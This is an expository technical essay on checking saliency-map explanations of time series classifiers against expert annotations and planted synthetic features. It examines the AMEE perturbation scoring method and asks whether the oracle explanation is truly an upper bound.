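# Checking explanations of sensor-data classifiers against expert annotations, and the limits of oracle explanations

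## Sensor recordings, saliency maps and what they can be checked against

Time series classification sorts recordings of a changing quantity into classes, for instance heartbeats into healthy and diseased. Programs do this accurately on many kinds of data, but most of the accurate ones give no reason for their decisions. Attribution methods try to explain a decision by marking the parts of the recording that mattered for it. These marks are hard to check because sensor data rarely come with annotations showing which parts matter.

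Sports scientists test leg power with the countermovement jump, in which the athlete stands with hands on hips, squats until the knees bend at 90 degrees, jumps as high as possible and lands on both feet. Bending the legs in the air or stumbling on landing spoils the test. In *Interpretable Time Series Classification using Linear Models and Multi-resolution Multi-domain Symbolic Representations* (2020), Le Nguyen, Gsponer and colleagues recorded ten volunteers' jumps with a motion sensor strapped to the dominant foot. Each volunteer made 20 correct jumps, 20 with bent legs and 20 with a stumble. Bluetooth failures lost two recordings, leaving 598. The sensor measured acceleration 1,024 times a second along three axes, x, y and z.

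Each recording is a time series, a list of values in time order, and each position in the list is a time point. Each axis is a channel. A recording with d channels and L time points is a table of d rows and L columns. Le Nguyen and colleagues reduced their table to a single row by computing the size of the acceleration, √(x² + y² + z²), at every time point. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2023), Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues kept all three rows for the same jumps. They note that, according to domain experts, the classes differ most visibly in channel y.

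A time series classifier takes such a table and returns a class, usually with a probability for every class. It learns to do this from recordings whose classes are known. Le Nguyen and colleagues trained classifiers on seven of the jumpers and tested them on the other three. After they cropped the recordings to the jump and resampled them to 500 time points, several very different classifiers did well. WEASEL, which counts short recurring patterns, got 1.7% of the test jumps wrong, their own classifier 2.8%, and ResNet, a deep neural network, 6.7%. The test set had about 180 jumps, so the best two differed by two jumps. A biomechanics expert who examined the classifiers found the reasons for WEASEL's successes and failures largely unknown.

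### Saliency maps and the explainers that produce them

A saliency map is a list of weights, one per time point, that indicate how much each point matters for a classification. For a recording with several channels, the map is a d by L matrix, the same shape as the recording. Software usually draws the map as colour over the curve. A program that produces saliency maps is called an explainer or an attribution method. Some explainers also give negative weights for evidence against the class. Researchers who compare maps often drop the sign and rescale the weights to a common range.

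The map that takes the least computation comes from a linear classifier. Ridge regression, for example, multiplies the value at each time point by a learned weight and adds up the products, so the weights can serve as the map, which is the same for every recording. The method ignores the order of the time points. In Serramazza and colleagues' experiments, it classified only 44% of the three-channel jumps correctly, against 88% for a stronger classifier on the same input, so its weights explain a classifier too inaccurate to be useful on this data.

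Le Nguyen and colleagues' classifier is also linear, but it works on symbols. It slides windows of various lengths along the recording, turns each window into a string of letters that stand for low to high values, and learns a coefficient for each string that helps separate the classes. To draw the map, the program adds each string's coefficient, divided by the number of times the string occurs, at every place it occurs. On the jumps, the map marked where the legs bend in flight and where the stumble happens on landing.

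Other explainers work on a classifier that is already trained. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), switches off random pieces of the input, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Altered inputs closer to the original count more in the fit. The linear model's coefficients are the weights of the map, and they describe the classifier only near that input.

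SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, also switches pieces off, but it divides the credit by a rule from game theory. A piece's weight, called its Shapley value, is the average change in the output when that piece is added to those already present, taken over all possible orders of adding the pieces. *timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020) adapted SHAP to time series by cutting the recording into slices. Most classifiers cannot accept a gap, so switching a slice off means replacing it with something else, such as an average value, random noise or the same slice from another recording. All points in a slice share one weight, so the map cannot show detail finer than a slice. Serramazza and colleagues used ten slices per channel for the jumps, which made each slice about 60 time points long.

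Integrated Gradients needs a neural network, or at least a classifier with gradients (a gradient here is the rate at which the output changes when one input value changes slightly). Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a neutral baseline x′, often all zeros, and move in a straight line to the actual recording x, accumulating gradients on the way. The weight of time point i is

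(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the network's output for the class. The weights add up to F(x) − F(x′), so the map accounts for the whole difference between the recording and the baseline. GradientSHAP replaces the one baseline with many reference recordings. It takes the gradient at a random point between each reference and the recording, multiplies it by the difference between the two, and averages, which approximates SHAP's values at a lower cost.

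Layer-wise relevance propagation takes the network's output score and passes it backwards one layer at a time, giving each unit a share according to its contribution, until the score is spread across the time points. Lundberg and Lee argued in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) that this method and LIME belong to one family built on Shapley values. Most of these explainers remain in regular use. *TimeSliver* (2026) proposes a newer method and compares it with LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP.

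### Different maps for the same recording

The choice of method matters because these methods often mark different time points. The maps can also differ between good classifiers. Mujkanovic and colleagues show this with GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements in which actors either draw a gun and point it or point with a bare finger. They used SHAP to explain two classifiers' decisions on one recording of a gun draw. The map for WEASEL mainly marked the draw. The map for the shapelet transform, a classifier that searches for short characteristic shapes, mainly marked the end of the movement, where the arm comes down. That part helps distinguish the two classes because an actor without a gun tends to let the hand swing past the place where the holster would be, which leaves a small dip in the curve that this recording lacks.

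Both differences are real, and neither classifier is much better than the other. The average accuracies of WEASEL and the shapelet transform differ by about one percentage point in the figures that Le Nguyen and colleagues collected for a large public archive of time series datasets. A user who picked a classifier by accuracy would therefore be choosing between two quite different maps more or less by chance.

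Maps from different classifiers disagree on many recordings besides this gesture. Mujkanovic and colleagues compared eight classifiers on recordings from 33 datasets and correlated the maps for each pair of classifiers. Most of the median correlations were below 0.40, and the highest was 0.56. They do not report the classifiers' accuracy in this comparison, so weak classifiers may account for some of the disagreement.

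Saliency maps for the same recording can differ even when the classifier is held fixed. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, show one recording and one network for which plain gradients and GradientSHAP give visibly different maps. Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026), in *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, held the explainer fixed too. They trained a network to recognise right bundle branch block, a disturbance of the heart's electrical conduction, from electrocardiograms with 97% accuracy. They then ran Integrated Gradients on it in two software libraries, with the same baseline and number of steps. Over 443 test recordings, the rank correlation between the two libraries' maps averaged −0.14 and never exceeded 0.5.

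Integrated Gradients, by definition, depends only on the function that the network computes. Two maps this far apart therefore suggest that at least one library computed something other than the textbook quantity, or that the two libraries explained different outputs of the network. In the example that Peter and colleagues plot, only one library's map marked the M-shaped wave by which cardiologists recognise the condition. The network may not have used that wave, so marking it does not show that the map is correct.

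### Three standards for checking a map

A saliency map can be correct in at least three senses. It could match the time points at which the classes differ, the parts of the recording the model uses to reach its output, or the parts an expert looks at.

An invented version of the jump data illustrates how the three can differ. Suppose there are two classes, normal and stumble, and every volunteer performs the stumbles last, when the strap on the foot has worked loose. The loose strap adds a faint tremor to the first 50 of the 500 time points, while the volunteer is still standing. The classes then differ in the tremor at points 1–50, the shape of the first impact at points 380–400, and the stumble itself at points 430–480. A classifier could reach high accuracy using the tremor alone, and suppose that this one does. A biomechanist who has never seen the classifier says that a stumble is visible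 in the landing, and marks points 400–500.

A map that marks points 1–50 is then exactly right about the model. It is true but incomplete as an account of the data, and it doesn't overlap the biomechanist's region. A map that marks points 430–480 lies entirely within the biomechanist's region and shows a real difference between the classes, but it is wrong about this classifier, whose output would stay the same if those points were flat. A map that marks the first impact, at points 380–400, would be right about the data but wrong when checked against either the model or the biomechanist's region.

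The real jump data include an example similar to the last of these cases. Le Nguyen and colleagues' map of the stumble class marked part of the first landing spike, which suggested that the acceleration just after contact differs between a good landing and a stumble. Their domain expert had not known this and considered it a new insight, but scoring the map against the expert's prior knowledge would have counted the marks as an error.

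*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out the established names for two of the standards, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which for a sensor recording means how well it matches what a knowledgeable person expects. Researchers assess faithfulness through proxies because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). Different proxies can lead to different verdicts. A common proxy for time series is to overwrite the points that a saliency map marks and measure how much the classifier's output changes.

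The differences between classes in the data do not depend on the model or on an expert's judgment, so locating them is a separate matter from both faithfulness and plausibility. The creator of a synthetic dataset knows where the classes differ because they put the differences there. A saliency map that marks exactly those points is called an oracle explanation.

The right standard for a saliency map depends on its purpose. If a classifier reacts to a loose strap, a map that shows this faithfully is of little use to an athlete who wants to know what went wrong in a jump, but an engineer who has to decide whether to trust the classifier needs that map, however odd it looks.

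### Why people can mark pictures and text more easily than signals

Research on images and text has been able to use human-marked regions more often than research on sensor data, mainly because almost anyone can mark the relevant parts of an image or a text. A person with no training can outline the dog in a photograph or underline the words that make a film review hostile.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME's map for one post gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The word did help predict the class in this dataset, and the classifier used it, but anyone who reads English can see that it has nothing to do with atheism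 or Christianity. In the jump data, the same fault would appear as colour over the first tenth of a wavy line, and most people couldn't tell whether that was reasonable.

Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021) argue in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on TimeSeries Data* that judging an explanation by eye works less well for temporal data than for pictures or text, because people often meet such data, as sound for example, but are not used to seeing it as a curve. Peter and colleagues illustrate this with recordings of a man and a woman saying the digit nine. A listener would tell the voices apart at once, but the plotted waveform shows little, and an explainer's weights lie scattered over the peaks. A person asked to mark the important time points in the waveform would have nothing sensible to mark. When Peter and colleagues moved the explanation to the frequency spectrum, the highest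 weights fell in the ranges typical of each voice, roughly 90 to 155 hertz for men and 165 to 255 for women.

Sensor data also lack some of the structure that makes objects in images easy to outline. Serramazza and colleagues observe that the pixels of one object tend to resemble each other and change sharply at its edge, whereas time series seldom have such clear borders, especially across all channels. The three colour channels of a photograph all carry needed information, but a sensor channel may contribute nothing to the classification or even hinder it, so an annotator has to judge which channels matter as well as which moments.

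Training partly makes up for this. The electrocardiogram is the standard exception, because its diagnostic patterns are well defined and a cardiologist can see them in the curve. But a cardiologist's time costs far more than that of someone who outlines objects in photos, and the available software reflects the shortage of annotated recordings. In the six packages for explaining time series classifiers that Peter and colleagues reviewed, all the datasets with known answers came from synthetic or predefined distributions.

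## The oracle explanation on synthetic data, and whether it is an upper bound

To make a synthetic dataset, researchers generate a background signal and alter some of its time points differently for each class. The altered points form the planted region. The oracle explanation gives every point in this region a weight of 1 and every other point a weight of 0.

Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2023), in *Robust Explainer Recommendation for Time Series Classification*, rank explainers on a scale with the oracle at the top and a random explanation, its weights drawn from a uniform distribution, at the bottom. They generally expect explainers to fall between the two, and call the oracle "the upperbound for any explanation method". Their definition of the oracle also allows known answers from domain experts, though they later write that the oracle exists only for synthetic data.

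The random explanation is not a lower bound because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, an explainer that consistently marks the wrong points does worse than one that marks points at random. The oracle is an upper bound when explanations are compared with the planted region, but some explanations beat it when the test measures damage to a classifier's accuracy.

### Recordings with a planted difference

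Nguyen and colleagues took their ten synthetic datasets from a benchmark that Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built for *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. The benchmark's recordings have 50 channels and 50 time points, but Nguyen and colleagues kept only the middle channel. Each dataset has two classes, with 500 recordings for training and 100 for testing. To make the classes differ, the generator adds 1 to each point in a planted region in one class and subtracts 1 in the other. The region covers 15 points (30% of the recording) in the five datasets named SmallMiddle and 5 points (10%) in the five named RareTime.

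Each of five processes generates the background for one SmallMiddle and one RareTime dataset. Harmonic is a sine wave plus noise, sin(2πft) + εₜ with f = 2, where εₜ is a new random number at each time point. PseudoPeriodic also varies the wave's height and frequency at random. CAR, a continuous autoregressive process, makes each value 0.9 times the previous one plus noise, so neighbouring values are similar. NARMA computes each value with a nonlinear rule that involves the previous ten values.

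The fifth background, GaussianProcess, is less clear. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as noise with mean 0 and variance 1, but Ismail and colleagues list plain noise of this kind separately from a mixture of Gaussian processes (random curves whose values are correlated over time). The name and the difficulty of the data both suggest the mixture. In plain noise, a program that averaged the five planted points of a RareTime recording would be right about 99% of the time. The best of Nguyen and colleagues' five classifiers reached 87%, and the worst reached 51%, about as good as guessing. On CAR and NARMA, all five classified every test recording correctly.

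Research groups have tended to write their own generators for this sort of data, and *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) offers a Python package to replace them. The package builds each recording as x = n + f, where n is the background and f is the class feature, which is zero outside a set window. It stores a mask with each recording that is one inside the window and zero elsewhere. This mask, read as a saliency map, is the oracle explanation. In Baer's example, the recordings have 100 time points and the background is Gaussian noise. The feature is a smooth pulse of height 3 for class 0 and an oscillation that repeats every 10 points for class 1. Each feature fills 30% of the recording, at a random position.

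Random placement makes the explainer's task harder, because a map that is the same for every recording can match the planted region only if the region stays in the same place. Ridge regression produces such a map, and on RareTime CAR its weights reach an F1 of 0.92 against the planted region. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of marked points that lie in the region with the share of the region that the map marks.)

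The mask records where the generator put the intended difference between the classes, but the generator can also create other differences by accident. Baer warns that the classes may end up with different overall signal statistics, which a classifier could exploit. Normalisation alone can cause this. Suppose a classifier first subtracts the mean from each SmallMiddle recording. Adding 1 to 30% of the points raised the mean by 0.3, so the subtraction lowers the 35 points outside the planted region by 0.3 in one class and raises them by 0.3 in the other. The classes now differ by 1.4 inside the region and by 0.6, in the opposite direction, at every point outside it. The mask still correctly marks what the generator changed, but it no longer covers everything the classifier can use. Some time series classifiers normalise their input internally, and Nguyen and colleagues mention this as one reason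 why evaluations of the same map may differ between classifiers.

### How AMEE ranks explanations

Nguyen and colleagues' procedure, AMEE (for "model-agnostic explanation evaluation"), scores a map by overwriting the time points that the map marks most strongly and measuring how far the accuracy of several classifiers falls. It does not use the mask for scoring.

These referee classifiers learn from the original training recordings and never train on altered ones. There are five candidates:

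- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stretches recordings in time to line them up and copies the class of the most similar training recording;
- MrSEQL, the linear classifier on strings of letters that Le Nguyen and colleagues used for the jumps;
- ROCKET, which passes a large number of random filters over the recording;
- ResNet, the deep neural network;
- WEASEL 2.0, a newer version of the pattern-counting classifier.

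A candidate becomes a referee if its accuracy is at least the average of the five candidates, or at least 90% when that average is above 90%. On RareTime GaussianProcess the average is 71%, which leaves three referees: WEASEL 2.0 at 73%, ROCKET at 80% and the nearest-neighbour classifier at 87%.

For a given map, AMEE then overwrites the k% of time points with the highest weights in each test recording, with k rising in steps from 0 to 100. It does so in four ways. The new value at time point t is

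- the mean μₜ of that time point over the whole dataset,
- a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μₜ and variance σₜ², the variance at that time point,
- the mean μ of all values at all time points, or
- a random draw from a normal distribution with the overall mean μ and variance σ².

Nguyen and colleagues use four replacements because no single one reliably hides part of a time series. Sensor datasets differ in scale and preprocessing, so a value that removes the signal in one may barely change it in another.

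After each step AMEE records a referee's accuracy, and the accuracies form a curve that starts at the referee's normal accuracy and usually falls. If the map marks the points that carry the difference between the classes, the curve should fall early and the area under it should be small. With q steps, the area is

EAUC = ½ · Δk₀ · Σᵢ₌₁^q (accᵢ₋₁ + accᵢ),

where accᵢ is the accuracy after step i and Δk₀ is the size of a step as a fraction, for example 0.1 for steps of 10%. AMEE computes this area for every combination of map, referee and way of overwriting.

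The areas aren't comparable across referees, since some classifiers are more robust to overwriting than others. For each pair of referee and overwriting method, AMEE therefore rescales the areas of all the maps so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1. It averages each map's rescaled areas over all pairs, rescales the averages from 0 to 1 again, and subtracts each from 1 to get the map's explanation power, where higher is better.

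A small invented example has three maps, two referees, one way of overwriting and steps of 25%.

| Referee | Map | Accuracy at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% | Area | Rescaled area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Oracle | 1.00, 0.60, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.5875 | 0.000 |
| A | Explainer | 1.00, 0.80, 0.60, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.6625 | 0.375 |
| A | Random | 1.00, 0.95, 0.80, 0.65, 0.50 | 0.7875 | 1.000 |
| B | Oracle | 0.90, 0.70, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.6000 | 0.200 |
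| B | Explainer | 0.90, 0.60, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.5750 | 0.000 |
| B | Random | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.7000 | 1.000 |

For instance, the oracle's first area is ½ × 0.25 × (1.60 + 1.10 + 1.00 + 1.00) = 0.5875. The average rescaled areas are 0.10 for the oracle, 0.1875 for the explainer and 1 for the random map. The second rescaling turns these into 0, 0.097 and 1, so the explanation powers are 1.00, 0.90 and 0.00.

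The oracle gets the maximum score of 1.00 here even though the explainer beat it under referee B. An explanation power of 1.00 means that a map had the best average of the maps compared, so some map always gets it. On real data, where AMEE has no oracle, the best explainer gets 1.00 however bad it is. Adding or removing the best or worst map can also change the other maps' scores.

AMEE's score also differs from faithfulness in the usual sense, because the referees may not include the classifier that a map explains. It reflects whether the marked points matter to accurate classifiers in general. On RareTime GaussianProcess, MrSEQL got only 51% of the recordings right, too few to serve as a referee, yet the map drawn from its coefficients had an explanation power of 0.65. The map probably caught part of the planted region, since its F1 was 0.34 against 0.21 for the random explanation. That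 is some evidence about the data, but hardly evidence that the map describes how MrSEQL, which was guessing, made its predictions.

### Two senses of "upper bound"

When explanations are scored against the planted region, the oracle is an upper bound by definition, because it is a copy of that region. Its F1 is 1.00 on all ten datasets and would be 1.00 on any other. It also gets the highest possible score on other measures of overlap with the region, such as the share of a map's total weight that falls inside it. This is true whether or not any classifier uses the planted points.

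The definition of the perturbation score does not guarantee that the oracle ranks first. The score depends on the referees' accuracy as points are overwritten, and another map can reduce that accuracy faster in at least two ways. First, it can put the points in a better order. The oracle gives all planted points the same weight, so in a SmallMiddle recording it does not determine which 5 of the 15 to overwrite in the first 10%. A map with graded weights can start with the points that the referees depend on most. The oracle also gives no order for the remaining points once the planted ones are overwritten. Second, another map can give weight to points outside the planted region, which may matter to a referee for reasons such as the normalisation described above.

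So the oracle's lead in AMEE is an empirical result. Nguyen and colleagues compared the oracle with a random explanation and eight explainers: GradientSHAP; Integrated Gradients; LIME and SHAP, each applied to both MrSEQL and ROCKET; MrSEQL's own map; and the weights of ridge regression. The oracle came first on nine of the ten datasets, and the random explanation came last on all ten.

The exception is RareTime Harmonic, where the ridge weights scored 1.00 and the oracle and Integrated Gradients both scored 0.94. However, the ridge weights had an F1 of only 0.65 against the planted region. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the calculation, rescaling with standard deviations instead of the minimum and maximum. The ridge weights still came first on this dataset, and the oracle still came first on the other nine.

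A gap of 0.06 is small, though. With two classes, a referee's accuracy seldom falls much below 50%, so two areas can differ by about 0.5 at most. Six per cent of that is 0.03, or three of the 100 test recordings, averaged over the steps. The scores are averages of five repetitions with no measure of spread, so the ridge weights' win could be due to chance. So could the oracle's narrow wins on RareTime, where the runner-up scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on the datasets the oracle won. Its lead was wider on SmallMiddle, where runners-up scored between 0.78 and 0.91.

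The oracle's rank also depends on the number of referees and ways of overwriting points. On RareTime GaussianProcess, it ranked sixth when Nguyen and colleagues used only one way of overwriting, either the mean of the time point or random draws around that mean. It ranked first when they used all four ways. With only the least accurate of the three referees, it ranked second, behind SHAP applied to ROCKET, and adding referees moved it to first. These choices made little difference on the easy datasets.

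Nguyen and colleagues take the oracle's rise as evidence that a mixed committee gives better rankings, because the result is closer to the known answer. This is a sensible way to calibrate a procedure, but it assumes that the oracle belongs at the top, so the oracle's first places can't also serve as independent evidence that it does. If the ridge weights on RareTime Harmonic really were better than the oracle at reducing the referees' accuracy, a procedure that ranked them first would be working correctly but would look slightly faulty by this standard.

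#### The 2020 method

The oracle did much worse under the group's earlier method, which Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim presented in *A Model-Agnostic Approach to Quantifying the Informativeness of Explanation Methods* (2020). That method adds a little Gaussian noise to the values of the marked points without replacing them. In the paper's example, a recording has ten points and k is 20%, so noise changes the two points with the highest weights from 257 to 258 and from 405 to 400. For comparison, the method also adds noise to the two points with the lowest weights. An explanation counts as informative if noise in the top points lowers the referees' accuracy more than noise in the bottom ones. The paper used three referees, MrSEQL, ROCKET and WEASEL, and had no oracle or random explanation. It listed upper and lower bounds, other ways of altering the data, and more varied referees as future work.

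When Nguyen and colleagues later ran this method on the ten synthetic datasets with its default noise, every explanation scored 0.00 on four of them because the noise was too weak to change any referee's accuracy. On SmallMiddle GaussianProcess, the oracle came last with 0.00, while the random explanation scored 0.42 and SHAP applied to MrSEQL scored 1.00. On RareTime CAR, the random explanation tied for first and the oracle tied for last. The oracle alone came first on two datasets, and on one of those the random explanation was close behind at 0.95.

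With much stronger noise, the oracle ranked first on seven datasets, second on RareTime PseudoPeriodic, third on RareTime Harmonic and sixth on RareTime GaussianProcess. The planted regions and the oracle were the same in all these runs, so the oracle's rank moved between first and last because of how the experimenters perturbed the data. The oracle is therefore not an upper bound under perturbation in general, since an upper bound would always rank first.

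### Does explanation power agree with the planted region?

Nguyen and colleagues report "high agreement" between explanation power and F1 on the synthetic data. Their example is SmallMiddle CAR, where the oracle ranks first and the ridge weights second on both measures. If the agreement held throughout, explanation power could be used to evaluate explanations on real data, where there is no mask to compare them with.

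They don't report a correlation, but their scores are enough to calculate one. The last column below gives the rank correlation between explanation power and F1 over the eight explainers. It excludes the oracle and the random explanation, since the useful question is whether the measures agree about the maps between those two.

| Dataset | Oracle's explanation power | Best explainer, with its explanation power and F1 | Rank correlation |
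|---|---|---|---|
| SmallMiddle CAR | 1.00 | Ridge weights, 0.79 and 0.86 | 0.91 |
| SmallMiddle NARMA | 1.00 | Ridge weights, 0.78 and 0.84 | 0.99 |
| SmallMiddle Harmonic | 1.00 | Ridge weights, 0.91 and 0.61 | 0.36 |
| SmallMiddle PseudoPeriodic | 1.00 | Ridge weights, 0.85 and 0.56 | 0.19 |
| SmallMiddle GaussianProcess | 1.00 | SHAP on ROCKET, 0.80 and 0.65 | 0.36 |
| RareTime CAR | 1.00 | Ridge weights, 0.95 and 0.92 | 0.99 |
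| RareTime NARMA | 1.00 | Ridge weights, 0.93 and 0.91 | 0.98 |
| RareTime Harmonic | 0.94 | Ridge weights, 1.00 and 0.65 | 0.75 |
| RareTime PseudoPeriodic | 1.00 | Ridge weights, 0.97 and 0.68 | 0.96 |
| RareTime GaussianProcess | 1.00 | SHAP on ROCKET, 0.98 and 0.51 | 0.52 |

The claim is right for CAR and NARMA, where every classifier is perfect. On the other backgrounds, it holds for RareTime PseudoPeriodic and roughly for RareTime Harmonic, but fails for the remaining four. With only eight explainers, a correlation of 0.36 is hard to distinguish from zero. The lowest correlation, on SmallMiddle PseudoPeriodic, looks worse than it is, because six of the eight F1 scores there lie between 0.54 and 0.58, so their order means little.

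The rankings by F1 and by explanation power differ more on SmallMiddle GaussianProcess. The ridge weights have the lowest F1 of all ten maps, 0.16, against 0.36 for the random explanation. GradientSHAP (0.19) and Integrated Gradients (0.24) also fall below the random explanation. Yet the same three maps have an explanation power between 0.43 and 0.53, about halfway from the random explanation to the oracle. MrSEQL's own map has the second-best F1 of the eight explainers, 0.61, but its explanation power is 0.48, slightly below that of the ridge weights. On SmallMiddle Harmonic, SHAP applied to MrSEQL is second by F1 and seventh by explanation power.

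Adding referees did little to fix this. Nguyen and colleagues report that on RareTime GaussianProcess, the ranking came closer to the F1 ranking as the committee grew from one referee to three. The oracle and SHAP on ROCKET did swap into the right order. But the ridge weights stayed third, although they rank fifth by F1, and GradientSHAP moved from a tie for fourth to fifth, although Nguyen and colleagues rank it seventh by F1.

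Part of the disagreement may come from how F1 is computed. Nguyen and colleagues rescale a map's weights from 0 to 1 and count a point as marked if its weight is above 0.5, whereas AMEE uses only the order of the weights. A SmallMiddle map could give one planted point a weight of 1, the other fourteen 0.4, and everything else less. Only one point would be marked under the 0.5 rule, so the map's F1 would be 0.125, well below that of the random explanation. But its top 30% would be exactly the planted region, so AMEE would treat it much like the oracle. A low F1 can therefore mean that a few points have much higher weights than the rest, and the ridge weights' F1 of 0.16 doesn't prove that they highlight the wrong points.

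The threshold can't explain all of the disagreement, because other researchers have found similar disagreements without one. Baer, Grau and colleagues (*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, 2025) planted features in eight synthetic datasets with recordings of 150 time points. Both classes had the same kind of feature (a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a trend), but in class 1 it was either twice as strong or twice as long. They trained two kinds of neural network and explained them with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and feature occlusion, which blanks out part of the input and records the change in output.

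They then scored every map twice. For the score against the mask, they averaged precision over all possible thresholds and adjusted the result so that chance level is 0. For the perturbation score, they overwrote points in order of importance, once starting with the most important and once with the least important, and took the average difference in the network's confidence between the two runs. Unlike AMEE, they computed this score with the same network that the map explains.

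The maps were better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets when scored against the mask, but better for class 0 in six when scored by perturbation. The rank correlation between the two scores, calculated for each dataset and class, ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. These correlations were calculated across single recordings, whereas explanation power compares explainers over a whole test set, and averages can agree even when the scores for single recordings don't. The reversal between the classes is harder to attribute to noise in single recordings, because it also appears in the averages.

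Ismail and colleagues had already met this problem in the full benchmark from which the AMEE datasets come. They replaced the marked points with fresh values from the process that generated the background, so the new values weren't foreign to the data. Even so, a steep drop in accuracy didn't show that a method had found the right points. In most cases, the methods with the steepest drops had the lowest precision and recall against the planted points. Low recall alone could mean that a method picked out only a few decisive points, but then its precision should have been high.

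Baer and colleagues suggest one reason why a mask score can underrate an explanation. For level shifts, their explainers seemed to mostly highlight the points where the level changes, and not the stretch in between. A network may need only those edges to recognise the shift. If so, a map that marks only the edges describes the network well but matches the mask poorly. All ten AMEE datasets contain planted level shifts, and the oracle weights the edges and the middle equally whether or not a referee uses both.

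## When a classifier does not use the planted signal

The oracle explanation is the best possible explanation of a classifier trained on the synthetic data, provided that four premises hold:

- all the information about the class lies in the planted region;
- the classifier uses the whole region;
- the classifier uses nothing outside the region;
- a perfect explanation marks exactly what the classifier uses.

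The argument depends mostly on the premises about the classifier. The premise about the data matters mainly because it is the usual reason for believing them, since training should give little weight to the rest of the recording if it holds nothing useful. The data premise also needs checking, because normalisation alone can spread class information beyond the mask, as described above. The premises about the classifier can fail even when the dataset is perfectly clean and the classifier gets nearly every recording right.

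### A classifier that uses three points out of fifteen

Suppose a classifier averages three of the 15 planted points in a SmallMiddle recording and ignores the other 47 time points. If the background were plain noise with variance 1, this classifier would be correct about 96% of the time. The planted shift moves the average to +1 or −1, while the noise in an average of three points has a standard deviation of only 0.58.

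A perfectly faithful map of this classifier marks only the three points. All three lie in the planted region, so precision is 1. Recall is 3/15 = 0.2, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.2 / (1 + 0.2) = 0.33. A random explanation with a threshold of one half marks about 25 points, of which about 7.5 are in the region, giving a precision of 0.3, a recall of 0.5 and an expected F1 of about 0.375. The faithful map therefore scores lower than the random explanation is expected to. The oracle scores 1.00, although 12 of the 15 points it marks have no effect on the classifier's output.

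Scoring precision alone would avoid penalizing the faithful map, but it would also give a perfect score to a map that marks only one planted point when the classifier uses all fifteen. Recall penalizes such omissions, but it is a fair measure only if the classifier uses the whole planted region.

Researchers met the same difficulty with graph neural networks, which classify graphs (sets of nodes joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule). The benchmarks plant a small pattern of links, called a motif, for the explainers to find. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) lists several ways in which comparison with the motif misleads, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) summarises them. One is redundant evidence. If part of the motif is enough for the right answer, nobody should expect an explainer to find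 all of it.

Faber and colleagues also warn of trivial explanations, which find the motif by a rule unrelated to the network's reasoning, such as marking a node's nearest neighbours. On SmallMiddle, a program that marked the middle 15 points of every recording would similarly get an F1 of 1.00 without running the classifier.

Some results from the synthetic experiments of Baer and colleagues seem to reflect redundant evidence. In one of their datasets, the classes differ in whether a level shift lasts 30 or 60 time points, and both of their networks classified every test recording correctly. For the longer shifts, though, Integrated Gradients scored −0.10 against the mask on each network, where 0 is chance level. The tendency to mark only the edges of a shift may explain part of the low score, but not all of it, because plain gradients scored 0.48 for the same class on one of the networks.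 At least one of the explainers was marking something other than what that network used.

### Shifts that a classifier can find without using time order

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, criticise the benchmark of Ismail and colleagues for assuming that the model uses all of the planted information and nothing else. They argue that a model may need only some of it and may also use information from outside the region. They also object that the benchmark plants a constant shift, a static property that a network can detect from something as simple as the mean of the recording. In real recordings, the difference usually lies in how values follow one another.

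Ridge regression directly tests the second objection because it ignores the order of the time points. Serramazza and colleagues used the Ismail benchmark to generate three datasets, each with 20 channels and 100 time points. The planted block covered 10 channels and 10 time points, or 5% of the table. Ridge regression classified every test recording correctly in all three datasets, while ROCKET, applied to all channels together, classified 87% to 100% correctly and a multichannel version of ResNet 82% to 100%. The ridge weights also matched the planted block almost exactly, with a recall of 1.0 on all three datasets and a precision of 1.0 on two and 0.83 on the third.

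Serramazza and colleagues recommend against using these datasets to study either time series classification or its explanations. The same method's poor accuracy on their real jump data supports this recommendation. But for ridge regression on these datasets, the four premises hold unusually well and the oracle is close to the best explanation, so their result doesn't show that the mask is wrong. Few people would choose ridge regression to classify a heartbeat or a stumble, though, because the shape of the curve matters there.

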